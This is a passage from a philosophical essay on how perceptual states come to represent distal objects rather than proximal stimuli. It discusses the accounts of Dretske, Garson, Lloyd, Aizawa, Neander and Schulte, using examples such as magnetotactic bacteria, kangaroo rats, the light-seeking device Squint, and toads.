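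Yet each input also makes it certain that one of the two inputs occurred, so on Dretske's definition they share that information too. He could answer that an input does not carry information about itself, and that the relevant information is about something else. He compares the inputs to messengers, whom we ignore to attend to the message. When a driver stops because he can see that he is almost out of petrol, we mention the petrol and not the position of the gauge's pointer. But a state caused by the inputs can carry information about them as well as about the object, so Dretske still needs to justify ignoring them.

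One of Dretske's own tests sharpens the difficulty. He asks why a child who has learned to recognise water has not learned to recognise oxygen atoms, since everything she correctly calls water contains them. He answers that we can test her with rust and air, which contain oxygen but are not water, and she will not call them water. We can test the creature in a similar way by separating the input from the object. If we produce the input for a 1 cm object at 10 cm with no 1 cm object present, R occurs. If we put a 1 cm object behind a leaf, R does not occur. By this test, the creature is sensitive to the input.

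Dretske designed the test to decide between two pieces of information that the same signals carry, so he could refuse to apply it to a choice between the signals and the object. That would be reasonable if we already had reason to think that R is about something beyond the signals. But the argument from constancy was supposed to supply that reason, so Dretske cannot assume it here.

Dretske also made an exception for relational properties. The equation for the height example describes one, since it relates the ratio to the signalled distance. So the creature's inputs do have something in common besides the information they carry about the object. Whether the same is true of human perception is an empirical question.

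### Long lists and changing lists

In the comments on The Brains Blog, the post's author suggests that the list of stimuli is probably infinite. Somebody might learn to see the bell through water, for example, or to recognise the different sound it makes there. Ryder doubts that the list is infinite rather than just long. But even an infinite list would not defeat the objection. Suppose that objects can be at any distance between 10 and 20 cm, and that the eye-muscle signal always indicates the distance exactly. Infinitely many inputs then cause R, but given R it is still certain that one of them occurred, and the same equation describes them all. The distal condition also has infinitely many instances, since objects 1 cm tall can have any number of shapes.

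The objector faces a more serious difficulty if the list of stimuli changes, because what R represents might stay the same while the stimuli that cause it do not. Dretske relied on this in 1986, when he argued that if an animal can learn new signs of a thing, there is no fixed list of stimuli for R to represent. Garson defends this argument and cites Barry Loewer's *From Information to Intentionality* (1987) among the works that dispute its details. So Garson takes Loewer to dispute the argument from learning, not Dretske's 1981 argument from constancy.

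## Does the ability to learn new signs rule out proximal content?

The argument from learning comes from Dretske's 1986 paper *Misrepresentation*, which is mainly about error. Dretske did not count false information as information, so information alone could not explain how a perception can be false. He now proposed that a state can have the function of indicating something and sometimes fail to perform it. He then had to explain how a state comes to have one such function rather than another, which again raised the choice between distal and proximal causes.

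### Natural meaning and functional meaning

Dretske borrowed natural meaning from the philosopher Paul Grice, who gave the example of spots that mean measles. As with information, a patient's spots cannot naturally mean measles if the patient does not have measles. But natural meaning requires only a local regularity, not a law of nature. A doorbell's ringing naturally means that somebody is at the door partly because squirrels do not ring doorbells. Dretske remarks that if doorbells were made of nuts and squirrels began to ring them, the ringing would lose this meaning.

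Functional meaning allows for error. On Dretske's definition, d's being G functionally means that w is F if

1. d has the function of indicating the condition of w, and
2. d performs this function partly by indicating, through its being G, that w is F.

Suppose a fuel gauge's needle sticks at "full" while the tank is empty. The needle's position does not naturally mean that the tank is full, because the tank is not full. But the needle has the function of indicating how much fuel there is, and it normally does so partly by pointing to "full" when the tank is full. Its position therefore still functionally means that the tank is full, so the gauge misrepresents the tank.

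People gave the gauge its function, but a theory of perception needs functions that do not depend on anybody's purposes. Dretske looked for them in biology, where natural selection can explain why an animal has a certain part. But, as with the toad, appealing to function does not automatically favour distant things. Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, had defined a representational system as any system whose function is to indicate, by its various states, how things stand with something else. One of his examples is a nerve cell that represents an "edge" in the light that reaches the eye, not in the scene.

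### The bacterium and the bar magnet

Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that align them with the earth's magnetic field. Oxygen is poisonous to these bacteria. In the northern hemisphere the field lines slope downwards, so the bacteria swim down to sediment that contains little oxygen. Southern bacteria have reversed magnets, so they also swim down. A bar magnet held in the right position near northern bacteria makes them swim up into water rich in oxygen, where they die.

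If the magnetosome's function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, it has misrepresented the water. If its function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, it has represented the field correctly, since the bar magnet changed the field. Dretske found no principled way to choose between these descriptions and concluded that such simple organisms have "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation".

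In *Naturalizing Semantics*, a dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, Slater (1990) asks why evolution does not settle the matter. If magnetic fields had not gone together with safe water, the mechanism would presumably never have evolved, so the explanation of why the bacteria have magnetosomes must mention more than the field. Dretske had considered a similar suggestion about fruit flies, whose light receptors help them reach humid places because dark places tend to be humid. He accepted this but said that the receptors help by indicating brightness. Likewise, he said, the magnetosome enables the bacterium to avoid oxygen by indicating the direction of the field.

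### From two routes to learning

Dretske next considered an animal that can detect a distant thing F in two ways. F can produce a proximal stimulus S1, such as a retinal image, or S2, such as a sound at the ear, and either is enough to cause the internal state R. As with the belief about Elmer, R does not indicate which route led to it. Dretske concluded that R can indicate F without indicating anything about the conditions between them.

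R still indicates that S1 or S2 occurred, which is the disjunction objection. Dretske saw this and answered that some animals can learn new signs. Garson illustrates the answer with an imaginary kangaroo rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight and sound. The rat often smells a snake while it can see or hear one, and eventually, through classical conditioning, the smell alone is enough to cause R.

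Suppose that R occurs only when there is a snake, and that at first the rat sees the snake in half of these cases and hears it in the other half. Given R, the probability that there is a snake is 1, and so is the probability that the rat has seen or heard one. After the rat has learned the smell, suppose that sight, hearing and smell each account for a third of the cases. Given R, the probability of a snake is still 1, but the probability that the rat has seen or heard one falls to 2/3. R therefore still indicates the snake but no longer indicates the original list of stimuli.

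The whole argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. R has the same indicating function throughout the animal's life.
2. R can have the function of indicating something throughout its life only if it normally indicates that thing throughout its life.
3. If the animal can recruit new signs, R does not indicate any one list of proximal stimuli throughout its life.
4. R does indicate F throughout its life, because every new sign that the animal learns is a sign of F.
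5. Therefore, R's function is to indicate F.

If this is right, the rat can misrepresent its surroundings. When a rustle of dry leaves causes R, R still functionally means that a snake is present, although it does not naturally mean this.

### Garson's version

On Dretske's formulation, R's content can be a snake over the rat's whole life and a list of stimuli at each moment. Someone could then object that he merely stipulates that the lifelong content is the one that matters. Garson thinks Dretske was wrong to put it this way, and that R never has a list of stimuli as its content, even for a moment.

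His reason is that on theories like Dretske's, content depends on function, and a function belongs to a mechanism that the whole species shares. One kangaroo rat may learn to respond to the smell of a snake, while another learns to respond to the alarm call of a bird. So no mechanism in the species has the function of producing R in response to sights, sounds and smells, or to sights, sounds and bird calls. But the species has a mechanism with the function of producing R in response to whatever stimuli the rat's association mechanism recruits.

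### Does the function stay the same?

In the comments on The Brains Blog, Ryder gives two reasons for doubting that R's function stays the same, one of which is that learning often changes what a concept is about. Someone may start with a single concept that conflates mass and weight, and later learn to distinguish them. It would be a mistake to insist that the concept had the same content all along.

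Garson can reply that learning changes the stimuli that cause R but not the function the rat inherited. This is plausible for a snake detector, because snakes threatened the rat's ancestors. It is much less plausible for the concept of mass, since evolution is unlikely to have given anyone a mechanism for indicating mass rather than weight. Dretske later argued, in *Explaining Behavior*, that learning can give a state the function of indicating something. If so, a function may change during an animal's life, and Garson can't rely on this reply.

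Ryder also objects to Dretske's inference that a mechanism must keep the same indicating function if it continues to serve the same need. Ryder argues that this implies only "a continued function to serve that need", which can be served in many ways. The rat needs to avoid snakebites, and a state that indicates certain sights and sounds this year, and certain smells as well next year, could keep it safe in both years. The objection works against Dretske's wording, but Garson's version relies on what natural selection favoured the mechanism for doing and does not infer the function from the need.

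Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that Garson's proposal is not viable because of two fundamental problems, "the empirical problem" and "the problem of changing response functions". A response function is what a system was selected to do in response to a given kind of cause. Any change in response functions during an animal's life would be a serious problem for Garson. Suppose the rat's mechanism acquires the function of responding to the smell once the rat has learned it. The mechanism would have the function of responding to two kinds of stimulus before the learning and three afterwards, so R could have a proximal content at each time. Garson therefore has to insist that one rat's learning creates no new functions. That follows if functions come only from selection among the rat's ancestors, but not on Dretske's later view.

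### Is there a proximal condition that does not change?

Ryder's third point is that there may be a list of stimuli that R indicates throughout the rat's life. If learning only adds signs, this is the longest list. Before the rat learned the smell, R occurred only when the rat had seen or heard a snake, so it also occurred only when the rat had seen, heard or smelt one. Given R, the probability that a stimulus on the longer list has occurred is 1 both before and after the rat learns the smell, just like the probability of the snake.

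One suggestion in the blog post was that some signs also drop out. Somebody who moves to an underwater cavern, for example, might stop responding to the sound a bell makes in air. Ryder asks how we could tell this from ordinary refinement of a representation, in which someone stops responding to things that used to mislead her. In any case, losing signs does not defeat his point, because whenever R occurs, one of the stimuli that cause R at some time in the rat's life has occurred.

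Garson's version rules out this list because natural selection did not favour a mechanism for responding to one rat's list. An objector could instead combine the lists of all possible rats, to include every stimulus that any of them could learn as a sign of snakes. But Dretske held that almost any stimulus can become a sign through learning. If so, the combined list contains nearly everything a rat can sense, and a rat almost always senses something on it. The probability that one of these stimuli is occurring would then be close to 1 whether or not R occurred, so R would indicate next to nothing by indicating the list. The combined list is a serious candidate for R's content only if rats can learn fairly few stimuli as signs of snakes.

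Slater finds a different weakness in the premise that R does not indicate any one list throughout the animal's life. Dretske calls R's meaning "time-invariant" if it stays the same, which could mean either that it cannot change or that it does not in fact change. An animal might be able to learn new signs but never meet any, so that S1 is always the only cause of R. If "time-invariant" means that change is impossible, R's connection with S1 is not time-invariant, but it is hard to see why a change that never happened should prevent R from having the function of indicating S1. Slater points out that Dretske let the meaning of a doorbell depend on how squirrels actually behave, not on how they might behave. If "time-invariant" means only that no change happens, R's connection with S1 is time-invariant, and the ability to learn does not rule out proximal content.

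Garson's version avoids this difficulty too. The sheltered animal's mechanism gets its function from the animal's ancestors, so if they recruited a variety of signs, the function does not depend on what this animal has learned. But if they had all learned exactly the same smell, their history would be no reason to say that the mechanism's function is to respond to whatever signs the animal recruits, rather than to sights, sounds and that smell.

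A more general proximal description causes more trouble. Garson says that the mechanism has the function of responding to whatever stimuli the association mechanism recruits, and these words mention stimuli but not snakes. Consider the following condition:

A stimulus is occurring that causes R from birth, or that has regularly accompanied stimuli that already caused R.

This condition is the same for every rat and doesn't change as a rat learns. Since it is also not a finite list, Garson's reason for rejecting lists doesn't apply to it, and R might have the function of indicating that the condition holds.

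A defender of Garson could answer that the smell accompanies the sight and the sound only because snakes produce all three, and that natural selection favoured recruiting the smell only for this reason. This is true, but a similar answer was available for the bacterium. Selection favoured the magnetosome only because the direction of the magnetic field correlated with safe water, and Dretske did not accept that this made safe water the content. If he was right, the fact that snakes explain the rat's learning does not make them the content of R, and if he was wrong, he did not need to appeal to learning to explain distal content.

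### Learning the wrong signs

The argument also assumes that every new sign the animal learns is a sign of F. Dretske made this true by definition, since he described learning as a process in which R comes to indicate stimuli that themselves indicate F. Slater calls an animal that learns only in this way a "Perfect Learner" and argues that there are none. Real animals develop aversions to harmless foods that taste unfamiliar, and they keep avoiding things long after the danger has passed.

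Suppose the rat learns the smell of a harmless lizard that often shares burrows with snakes, and in a quarter of the cases where R occurs, the rat has smelt a lizard and there is no snake. The probability of a snake, given R, is then only 3/4. Natural meaning allows for some unreliability, but Dretske did not specify how much. Slater imagines a retired psychologist who trains more and more pigeons to press doorbells, and asks when a ringing bell stops being a sign of a person at the door. She thinks the answer depends on how much someone wants visitors and what other evidence of visitors they have. If so, natural meaning depends on the interests and beliefs that Dretske hoped to use it to explain.

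Only the learning of false signs threatens Dretske's argument, not the failure to learn genuine ones. Slater describes an experiment by the psychologist Robert Rescorla in which two groups of rats heard a tone that always came with an electric shock. One group also received shocks without the tone. The tone did not later interfere with this group's bar-pressing, Rescorla's measure of whether the rats had learned to associate it with the shock. These rats did not learn the sign, even though the shock was certain given the tone. Dretske could accept this result, because missing a genuine sign does not make an animal's other signs any less reliable.

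An appeal to evolution should make false signs easier to accommodate, because a mechanism can fail to perform its function. If the mechanism's function is to produce R in response to snakes, a rat that produces R in response to the smell of lizards is misrepresenting lizards as snakes. On Garson's wording, however, the association mechanism is performing its function, because the lizard's smell is a stimulus that it has recruited. To count this response as an error, Garson would have to say that the mechanism has the function of responding to snakes, or of recruiting only signs of snakes. That may well be right, but it assumes a distal function, which the argument from learning was supposed to establish.

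### Which states can recruit new signs?

Garson thinks it is an advantage of Dretske's solution that it relies on an observation about some animals instead of an additional principle, such as a rule against disjunctive contents. But the solution then depends on the facts about those animals. His kangaroo rat example is hypothetical, and the argument applies to a real animal only if the new sign causes the same state as the old ones.

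Experiments like Rescorla's measure behaviour, so they do not directly test whether a learned sign causes the same internal state as the original stimulus. A tone may stop a rat from pressing a bar because it makes the rat afraid, without causing the sensation that the shock causes. The smell of a snake might make a kangaroo rat flee without putting it in the visual state that occurs when it sees a snake. Slater notes a related vagueness in Dretske's discussion. Dretske's notation comes from research on reflexes, but he describes R as a state that controls avoidance, and most avoidance behaviour is not a reflex.

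If R is the state that makes the rat flee, sights, sounds and smells can plausibly all cause it. The argument would then apply to a state the senses share, and would not show that the rat's visual state represents a snake rather than a retinal image.

Size constancy raises the same difficulty, because the viewer must use signs of distance but need not learn new ones. If her visual system used a fixed set of signs for size, the argument from learning would give no reason to say that her experience represents the ball's size rather than the corresponding list of stimuli.

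## Are several input channels necessary, or sufficient, for representing a distant object?

The argument from learning does not apply to a viewer born with all the signs of distance she will ever use. A theory that the philosopher Dan Lloyd proposed in *Simple Minds* (1989) might apply. Lloyd kept the idea that several channels lead to one state but rejected Dretske's appeal to learning, so his theory, unlike Dretske's, allows for innate representations. *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation* (Aizawa, 1994) explains the theory and argues that it fails.

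### Lloyd's three conditions

Lloyd does not require a state to make anything certain, as Dretske did. He asks only whether the state R makes a difference to the probability of an event o:

Pr(o | R) ≠ Pr(o).

If R makes a difference to the probability of o, then o also makes a difference to the probability of R. But a name represents a person without the person representing the name. Lloyd therefore adds that R depends on o, and not the other way round, if Pr(o | R) is greater than Pr(R | o).

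Lloyd also holds that states represent only natural events, whose parts belong together in a larger whole. Fertilisation, gestation and birth are parts of one natural event, reproduction, but giving birth and withdrawing $10,000 from a bank account do not make up a natural event, and neither does an arbitrary "this or that". This restriction gives Lloyd an answer to the objection that R represents a proximal disjunction, but it may exclude too much. Aizawa is unsure whether Lloyd means that we can represent only natural kinds, in which case nobody could represent cars, skyscrapers or Benjamin Franklin.

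According to Lloyd, R is a representation if it meets three conditions:

1. **Multiple channels.** R depends on at least two events in different channels occurring together, and does not occur otherwise.
2. **Convergence.** There are single events on which all of these channels depend. R represents whichever of them has the highest probability given R, and is ambiguous if there is a tie.
3. **Uptake.** R can cause another representation or a noticeable piece of behaviour.

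Lloyd illustrates the conditions with Squint, an imaginary device that has to move towards light to survive. Squint has two light sensors, which feed a gate that fires only when both sensors fire at the same time. The firing of the gate is R, and it starts a motor that moves Squint forward.

The first condition would be trivial if R only had to change the probability of two events occurring together. Anything that makes rain more likely also makes it more likely that it will rain and an unrelated coin will land heads, so a state with one channel could meet the condition if we paired that channel with an irrelevant event. Requiring both events for R prevents this, because R can occur without the irrelevant one.

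### Why two sensors are better than one

Squint's sensors sometimes fire when there is no light. Lloyd imagines that Squint's ancestors had one sensor, and that natural selection favoured a second because it made them more reliable. Suppose that each sensor misfires 5 percent of the time in the dark, independently of the other. Both then misfire only 0.25 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.05).

Suppose also that a lamp is shining 10 percent of the time and that each sensor detects it 90 percent of the time. If a single sensor fires, the probability that a lamp is shining is about 0.67. If the gate fires, it is about 0.97. But the gate misses the lamp 19 percent of the time, while one sensor misses it 10 percent.

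This gain in reliability depends on the gate requiring both sensors. In Dretske's 1986 example, either of two stimuli was enough to cause the state. If either of Squint's sensors were enough, Squint would misfire 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent of the time, almost twice as often as with one sensor.

Lloyd and Dretske therefore use several channels in opposite ways. In Dretske's animal, R does not indicate which channel was active, but in Lloyd's Squint, R guarantees that both sensors fired. Lloyd also allows a gate that fires when a majority of its sensors do. With three sensors, R would not indicate which two had fired, but it would still guarantee that some pair had. So Lloyd needs a different reason from Dretske's for saying that R represents the lamp.

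His reason comes from where the sensors point. Each sensor responds to a lamp anywhere along its line of sight, and the two lines cross in a region O. One lamp in O triggers both sensors. Two lamps outside O, one on each line, can also trigger both. Lloyd excludes such pairs because two separate lamps are not a single natural event, and because a pair is less likely than one lamp in O. If each region independently contains a lamp 1 percent of the time, two given regions both contain one 0.01 percent of the time.

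R therefore represents a lamp in O, and Squint makes a mistake when two other lamps cause R. With only one sensor, Squint could not distinguish a lamp in O from a nearer or farther one on the same line. Lloyd concluded that a one-sensor Squint would have information but no representations, and the same should be true of the bacterium, which has a single magnetic sensor.

### The dominoes

Aizawa offers a counterexample made of dominoes. One domino falls and knocks over two others. A fourth falls when, and only when, both of these have fallen, and it knocks over a row of dominoes that starts a motor. The motor moves the box containing the dominoes. The two dominoes in the middle are the channels, both depend on the first domino, and the movement of the box counts as behaviour, so the arrangement meets all three conditions. But the fall of the fourth domino only carries information about the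 fall of the first, without representing it, just as each domino in the row carries information about the one before.

Lloyd could reply that the dominoes do represent something. Lloyd's later paper *Consciousness and Its Discontents* argues that very simple things can have content without being conscious. If only one courier ever visits a remote cabin, its doorbell represents her on any theory that explains content by reliable signs, though it is not aware of her. Someone who accepts this has little reason to deny that the dominoes represent something.

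The dominoes could even misfire in the way Squint does. If two marbles knocked over the middle dominoes separately, the fourth would fall while the first was still standing. But this hardly seems like a mistake. Squint's response to two lamps does seem like a mistake, because Squint needs light, but none of Lloyd's three conditions involves needs. He could add that the behaviour must serve a need, or that selection must have favoured the mechanism, but he would then be relying on function, as Dretske did in 1986.

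Dretske's theories exclude the dominoes because dominoes do not learn. Requiring several routes would not exclude them. Suppose that either of the middle dominoes can knock over the fourth by itself, and that sometimes only one of them falls. The fall of the fourth domino then carries the information that the first one fell, but not which route connected the two falls. The belief about Elmer has the same pattern, yet the dominoes still do not represent anything. Having several routes may help determine what a state represents, but it is not enough to make the state a representation.

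### One good channel or two poor ones

Aizawa also questions the connection between the number of channels and reliability. He imagines that Squint loses a sensor in an accident, and that a surgeon can either divide the remaining channel into two noisier ones or improve it in a way that makes a second channel impossible. Suppose the undivided channel misfires 0.1 percent of the time, and each half would misfire 5 percent of the time. The two halves would misfire together 0.25 percent of the time, more often than the undivided channel. Lloyd valued several channels because they make a device more reliable, yet his conditions favour the operation that makes Squint less reliable.

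Lloyd might drop the first condition and require reliability instead. But reliability comes in degrees, and Aizawa thinks that representation typically does not. Since Lloyd rejected Dretske's requirement that the probability be 1, he would need a principled reason to set the threshold at, say, 75 percent rather than 67 or 90.

### The listener with one ear

Lloyd could instead insist on several channels whether or not they improve reliability. Aizawa objects with the case of a person who can hear with only one ear. She can describe a trumpet solo and carry on a conversation much as other people can, so she seems to represent trumpets and voices. Her eyes do not provide the second channel that Lloyd requires, because she can hear the trumpet with them closed.

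Someone might count each nerve cell that carries signals from a listener's ear as a channel. Aizawa replies that these cells converge on the vibrations of the eardrum, or perhaps of the bones in the ear, so the listener would represent something in her own ear instead of the trumpet. Counting cells might work better for sight, since each light-sensitive cell in the retina absorbs its own light, and the eye has no part like the eardrum whose movement drives them all. But it would be strange if sight represented distant objects while hearing represented only what happens in the ear.

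Lloyd could answer that the listener is not a counterexample because his three conditions are meant to be sufficient for representation, not necessary. Aizawa takes this to be Lloyd's considered view, and Lloyd admits that the conditions do not cover thoughts about abstract objects, for example. Aizawa responds that a set of sufficient conditions should not include redundant ones. The listener meets the other two conditions and represents the trumpet, so the condition about channels seems redundant.

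This does not quite show that the other two conditions are sufficient, because the listener might represent the trumpet for some further reason. But she hears much as other people do, so whatever explains the content of her hearing probably explains the content of theirs. Lloyd can avoid the counterexample only by leaving the explanation of ordinary hearing to another theory.

### The lamp or its light

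Lloyd also wanted his conditions to solve the distality problem, which he called the problem of linear specificity. R depends on the lamp in O, but also on the current in the lamp's circuit, the person who pressed the switch, and the light that travels to the sensors. Lloyd assumed that, given R, the lamp is the most probable of these. Aizawa replies that light travelling from O to the sensors must be more probable than the lamp, because the lamp can trigger R only by sending light to the sensors.

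This reply is too strong as it stands. If all the light from O comes from a lamp there, that light can't be more probable than the lamp. We could describe the light more loosely, as light that reaches both sensors from anywhere. Such light is more probable than a lamp in O if nothing blocks it, because it also reaches both sensors when two other lamps cause R. But Lloyd could deny that light from two different lamps is a single natural event.

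Lloyd still has to exclude the light from O as what R represents. Suppose that there is a lamp in O 10 percent of the time and that fog blocks its light on a fifth of these occasions. The sensors always detect light that reaches them, and when none does, they misfire together 0.25 percent of the time. Given R, the probability of a lamp in O is then 0.9727, and the probability that its light reached the sensors is 0.9721. The lamp is more probable only because both sensors occasionally misfire when fog hides a lamp. Without such cases the two probabilities would be equal, and R would be ambiguous by Lloyd's rule. If there is sometimes a mirror in O that reflects light from elsewhere, the light may be more probable than the lamp.

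Lloyd might say that light travelling to two sensors is two events, but his own tests suggest that it is one. He held that we refer to an artificial event with a plural noun, a conjunctive phrase or a specially coined term, and Aizawa points out that "light passing from O" to the sensors is none of these. This grammatical test is weak, since we can find a singular phrase for almost anything. But Lloyd's test of parts and wholes seems to give the same result, because both beams are parts of the lamp's shining, as birth is part of reproduction.

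The crossing of the sensors' lines also does not determine whether R represents the lamp or its light. It helps to locate the lamp, but the light comes from the same place. Aizawa adds that Lloyd's conditions do not require the overlap between the sensors' fields to be small. If the second sensor covers the first's whole field, Squint meets the conditions but can't locate the lamp any better than with one sensor. Lloyd could require the fields to differ, since he describes the channels as having slightly different points of view, but R would still be ambiguous between the lamp and its light.

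Lloyd's explanation of error depends on the same choice. Two lamps outside O cause a mistake only if R represents something in O. If R represents light that reaches both sensors from anywhere, R is correct in that case. Aizawa concludes that if R's object is proximal, R is mistaken even when a lamp in O causes it. This does not seem to follow, because the lamp causes R by sending light to the sensors, so the light that R represents is present. But he is right that the mistakes Lloyd described cannot occur if the two fields are the same, because a lamp anywhere in the shared field then makes R correct, and only misfires are errors.

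Choosing the most probable candidate also makes it hard to say which property R represents. Aizawa observes that a physical object is always at least as probable as a bird, so R might represent only the most general features of things. If we compare more specific candidates instead, R represents whichever is easiest to detect. In his example, Squint's sensors respond to cardinals, and large males nearby trigger them most often because they are bright and fill more of its visual field. R would then mean "large male cardinal two feet away", and Squint would be mistaken whenever it caught and ate a female.

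### Tracing the channels back to one source

Lloyd might do better without the rule about probability. *Mental representation from the bottom up* (Lloyd, 1987) had described the content of a representation as the single source from which information reaches a device over several channels. One could develop this by tracing the channels back from R and stopping at the nearest event they share. In Squint, this excludes the light at either sensor, because the light at one sensor does not affect the other. It also excludes the switch, because the lamp is nearer to R. Someone could still ask whether the content is the light just as it leaves the lamp, but the rule excludes everything after the two beams separate.

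For a listener with two working ears, the rule excludes both eardrums from what she hears. But if she goes deaf in one ear, the nearest cause that the nerve cells from her other ear share is the movement of its eardrum. The rule then implies that she hears her eardrum instead of trumpets, even though she can still describe a trumpet solo.

Dretske's 1981 argument from constancy does not have this consequence because, as Aizawa notes, the 1981 account did not require several channels. One ear can supply all the variety in stimuli that the argument needs, so losing the other does not affect the argument. The proximal disjunction, here the set of eardrum movements that can cause her experience, is still a candidate for the content of that experience. If she nevertheless hears the trumpet, something other than a second channel must exclude the eardrum movements as the content.

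## Is it constancy mechanisms in particular that secure distal content?

Schulte's explanation does not depend on how many ears a listener has. On his 2018 theory, a perceptual state represents something distant only if it is produced by a constancy mechanism, a process that gives rise to perceptual constancy. Dretske had combined constancy with a theory of information in 1981, whereas Schulte combines it with Karen Neander's theory of biological function, which needs explaining first.

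### What the toad's visual system has the function to do

On Neander's theory, a perceptual state represents whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to. A system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. The state's normal cause is the kind of thing that caused such states on the past occasions that led natural selection to favour the system.

Neander has a test for which property of a worm activates the toad's T5(2) cells. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, sets it out. A thing causes an effect because it is D, and not because it is Q, if

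1. it would still have caused the effect had it been D but not Q, and
2. it would not have caused the effect had it been Q but not D.

A piece of cardboard that moves like a worm activates the cells, but food that lacks a worm's shape and movement does not. The cells therefore respond to a small elongated object moving parallel to its longest axis, and a toad that snaps at the cardboard has not misperceived it.

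The theory still allows for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) mentions frogs with a damaged thalamus, which try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. In these frogs, a state whose normal cause is something small occurs in response to something large.

The test picks out a property of the worm, but it does not explain why the state is about the worm and not the toad's retina. Neander accepted that the toad's visual system has the function of responding to both, because she held that if selection favoured a system for doing one thing by doing another, it favoured the system for doing both. By the same reasoning, the system also has the function of responding to the light and to the brain states that precede the activity of the T5(2) cells. Without a further condition, the toad's state would represent all of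 these.

### Neander's solution

Neander adds a condition about means and ends. Suppose that selection favoured the toad's visual system for producing a state R in response to both worms and worm-shaped retinal images. R represents the worm if responding to the image was a means of responding to the worm, but not vice versa. Garson restates this in terms of information. The worm is the content because the retinal image carries information about the worm, but not vice versa.

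According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga have questioned whether this condition is consistent with Neander's basic idea. The doubt is understandable, because the visual system does have the function of responding to retinal images, and on her basic idea that should make the images part of what R represents. Schulte thinks the condition is consistent with the rest of Neander's theory but sometimes selects the wrong content.

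### The insects that turn red

Schulte imagines insects that turn red whenever they eat potassium. Toads need potassium, so they have evolved to snap at these insects only when the insects are red.

With real worms, the chain of means and ends stops at the worm's shape and movement. The worm's food value explains why snapping was useful to toads, but it does not affect their T5(2) cells. In Schulte's example, potassium does affect the toad's brain, because it turns the insect red and so changes the light that reaches the toad's eyes. The toad responds to potassium by responding to red, just as it responds to red by responding to a retinal image. Neander's condition therefore implies that the toad's state represents the insect as rich in potassium.

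Neander holds that perceptual states represent visible surface properties, not hidden ones, so she has to change her condition or, as Garson says, accept that they can represent hidden properties too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schulte thinks Neander's theory may also give the wrong content in some actual cases, such as smell.

Neander might try to exclude potassium with her test for properties. A toad would snap at an insect that had eaten no potassium if we dyed it red, and would ignore a potassium-rich insect if we dyed it grey, so the toad seems to respond to insects because they are red. But the test compares two properties of one cause. If we apply it to two links in a causal chain, it favours the retinal image over the worm, because the image would activate the toad's cells without a worm, and a hidden worm would not activate them. The test therefore helps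 Neander only if potassium and redness belong to the same link, and she would have to argue that they do, since the insect eats the potassium before it turns red.

### Schulte's argument from constancy

Schulte keeps Neander's basic idea but replaces her condition about means and ends. His argument, which Balthazar quotes, begins with a toad and an object 1 cm tall. The object's retinal image is 2 degrees high when it is far away and 32 degrees high when it is very close. These angles correspond to distances of about 29 cm and just under 2 cm. The T5(2) cells become active in both cases, so no single type of retinal pattern is present whenever worms activate them in the normal way. Schulte concludes that the worm-like object is the only external state that is always present, so the visual system has the function of responding to such objects but not to any particular type of retinal pattern.

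Experiments on frogs support the premise. Adams and Maher (2017), in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, quote Schulte's 2012 summary of them. Early researchers thought that certain cells in the frog's retina, which respond strongly to small dark moving spots, were almost solely responsible for its feeding response, and nicknamed them "bug detectors". Later work showed that frogs usually ignore small spots on the retina that come from large, distant objects, but respond to large spots that come from small, nearby ones.

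Misleading stimuli are less of a problem for Schulte's argument than for Dretske's 1981 argument, because they no longer make the proximal disjunction a better candidate than the object. Schulte counts only the occasions that explain why selection favoured the visual system, and on those occasions there was something worm-like in front of the toad. The object and the disjunction of retinal patterns were both present every time, so Schulte needs only a reason to prefer the object when the two are otherwise equally good candidates.

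On this account, having a constancy mechanism is not enough to secure distal content. Balthazar imagines a species whose surroundings are so uniform that a distal property D always produces the same proximal stimulus. The animals' visual system could keep R constant if the stimulus varied, but the stimulus never varies, and selection favours the system under these conditions. Every past occasion that gave the system its function included both D and that one stimulus, so both are normal causes of R. If later generations move to a more varied environment and begin to use the mechanism, the additional stimuli are not normal causes, and R's function does not change.

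Balthazar calls this a minor complaint. He thinks Schulte could amend the theory or accept the result. Such a history seems unlikely, because selection would not favour a constancy mechanism that made no difference, though one might arise as a by-product. Still, the example shows that, on Schulte's theory, past variety in the stimuli matters as well as the ability to cope with variety.

Size constancy also depends on distance cues, and perceivers seem to represent distance itself. The philosopher Todd Ganson objects that Neander's theory cannot explain how they represent distance when the visual cue is only statistically related to it. The theory requires that a state represent only something that can cause it, and distance does not cause such a cue. Schulte's version has the same causal requirement, so the objection seems to apply to it too.

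### Naturalness and immediacy

The proximal disjunction is also present on every normal occasion. To exclude it, Schulte adds a naturalness condition: the content of a perceptual state is its "most natural (least disjunctive) normal cause". A worm-like object is a less disjunctive cause than the long list of retinal patterns such objects produce, so the object is the content.

The naturalness condition does not settle the insect case, because "red" and "rich in potassium" are equally natural. Schulte therefore adds an immediacy condition. If several normal causes satisfy the naturalness condition, the state represents the one nearest to the perceiver in the causal chain. The insect's colour is nearer than its potassium, so the toad represents the insect as red.

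The immediacy condition moves the content towards the perceiver, so it gives the right result only if constancy and naturalness have already excluded everything too close. Suppose a creature lacks size constancy and its state Q always follows the same visual angle. That angle is present on every normal occasion and seems no less natural than a worm, so the immediacy condition would select it. The same would happen to a creature with size constancy if its varied stimuli shared a sufficiently natural property. Balthazar argues that the stimuli involved in colour constancy share such a property.

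Brain states raise a similar difficulty. Some pattern of activity in the cells that feed the T5(2) cells may be present every time, and it would be nearer than the worm. Schulte avoids this because his theory considers only external states, and he evidently counts patterns of stimulation on the retina among them. Artiga and Sebastián objected to a similar restriction in Eliasmith's theory, arguing that some states do represent the brain or body. The objection matters less here, since Schulte is explaining only how we perceive the outside world.

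### Constancy or any many-to-one mapping?

Garson argues that constancy mechanisms are only one kind of mechanism that does what Dretske's 1986 argument requires, which is to turn many different sensory inputs into one state. A mechanism that lets an animal detect a rattlesnake by sight, hearing or touch also does this. As far as Garson can tell, constancy mechanisms always produce states that belong to a single sense, so the rattlesnake detector is not one of them.

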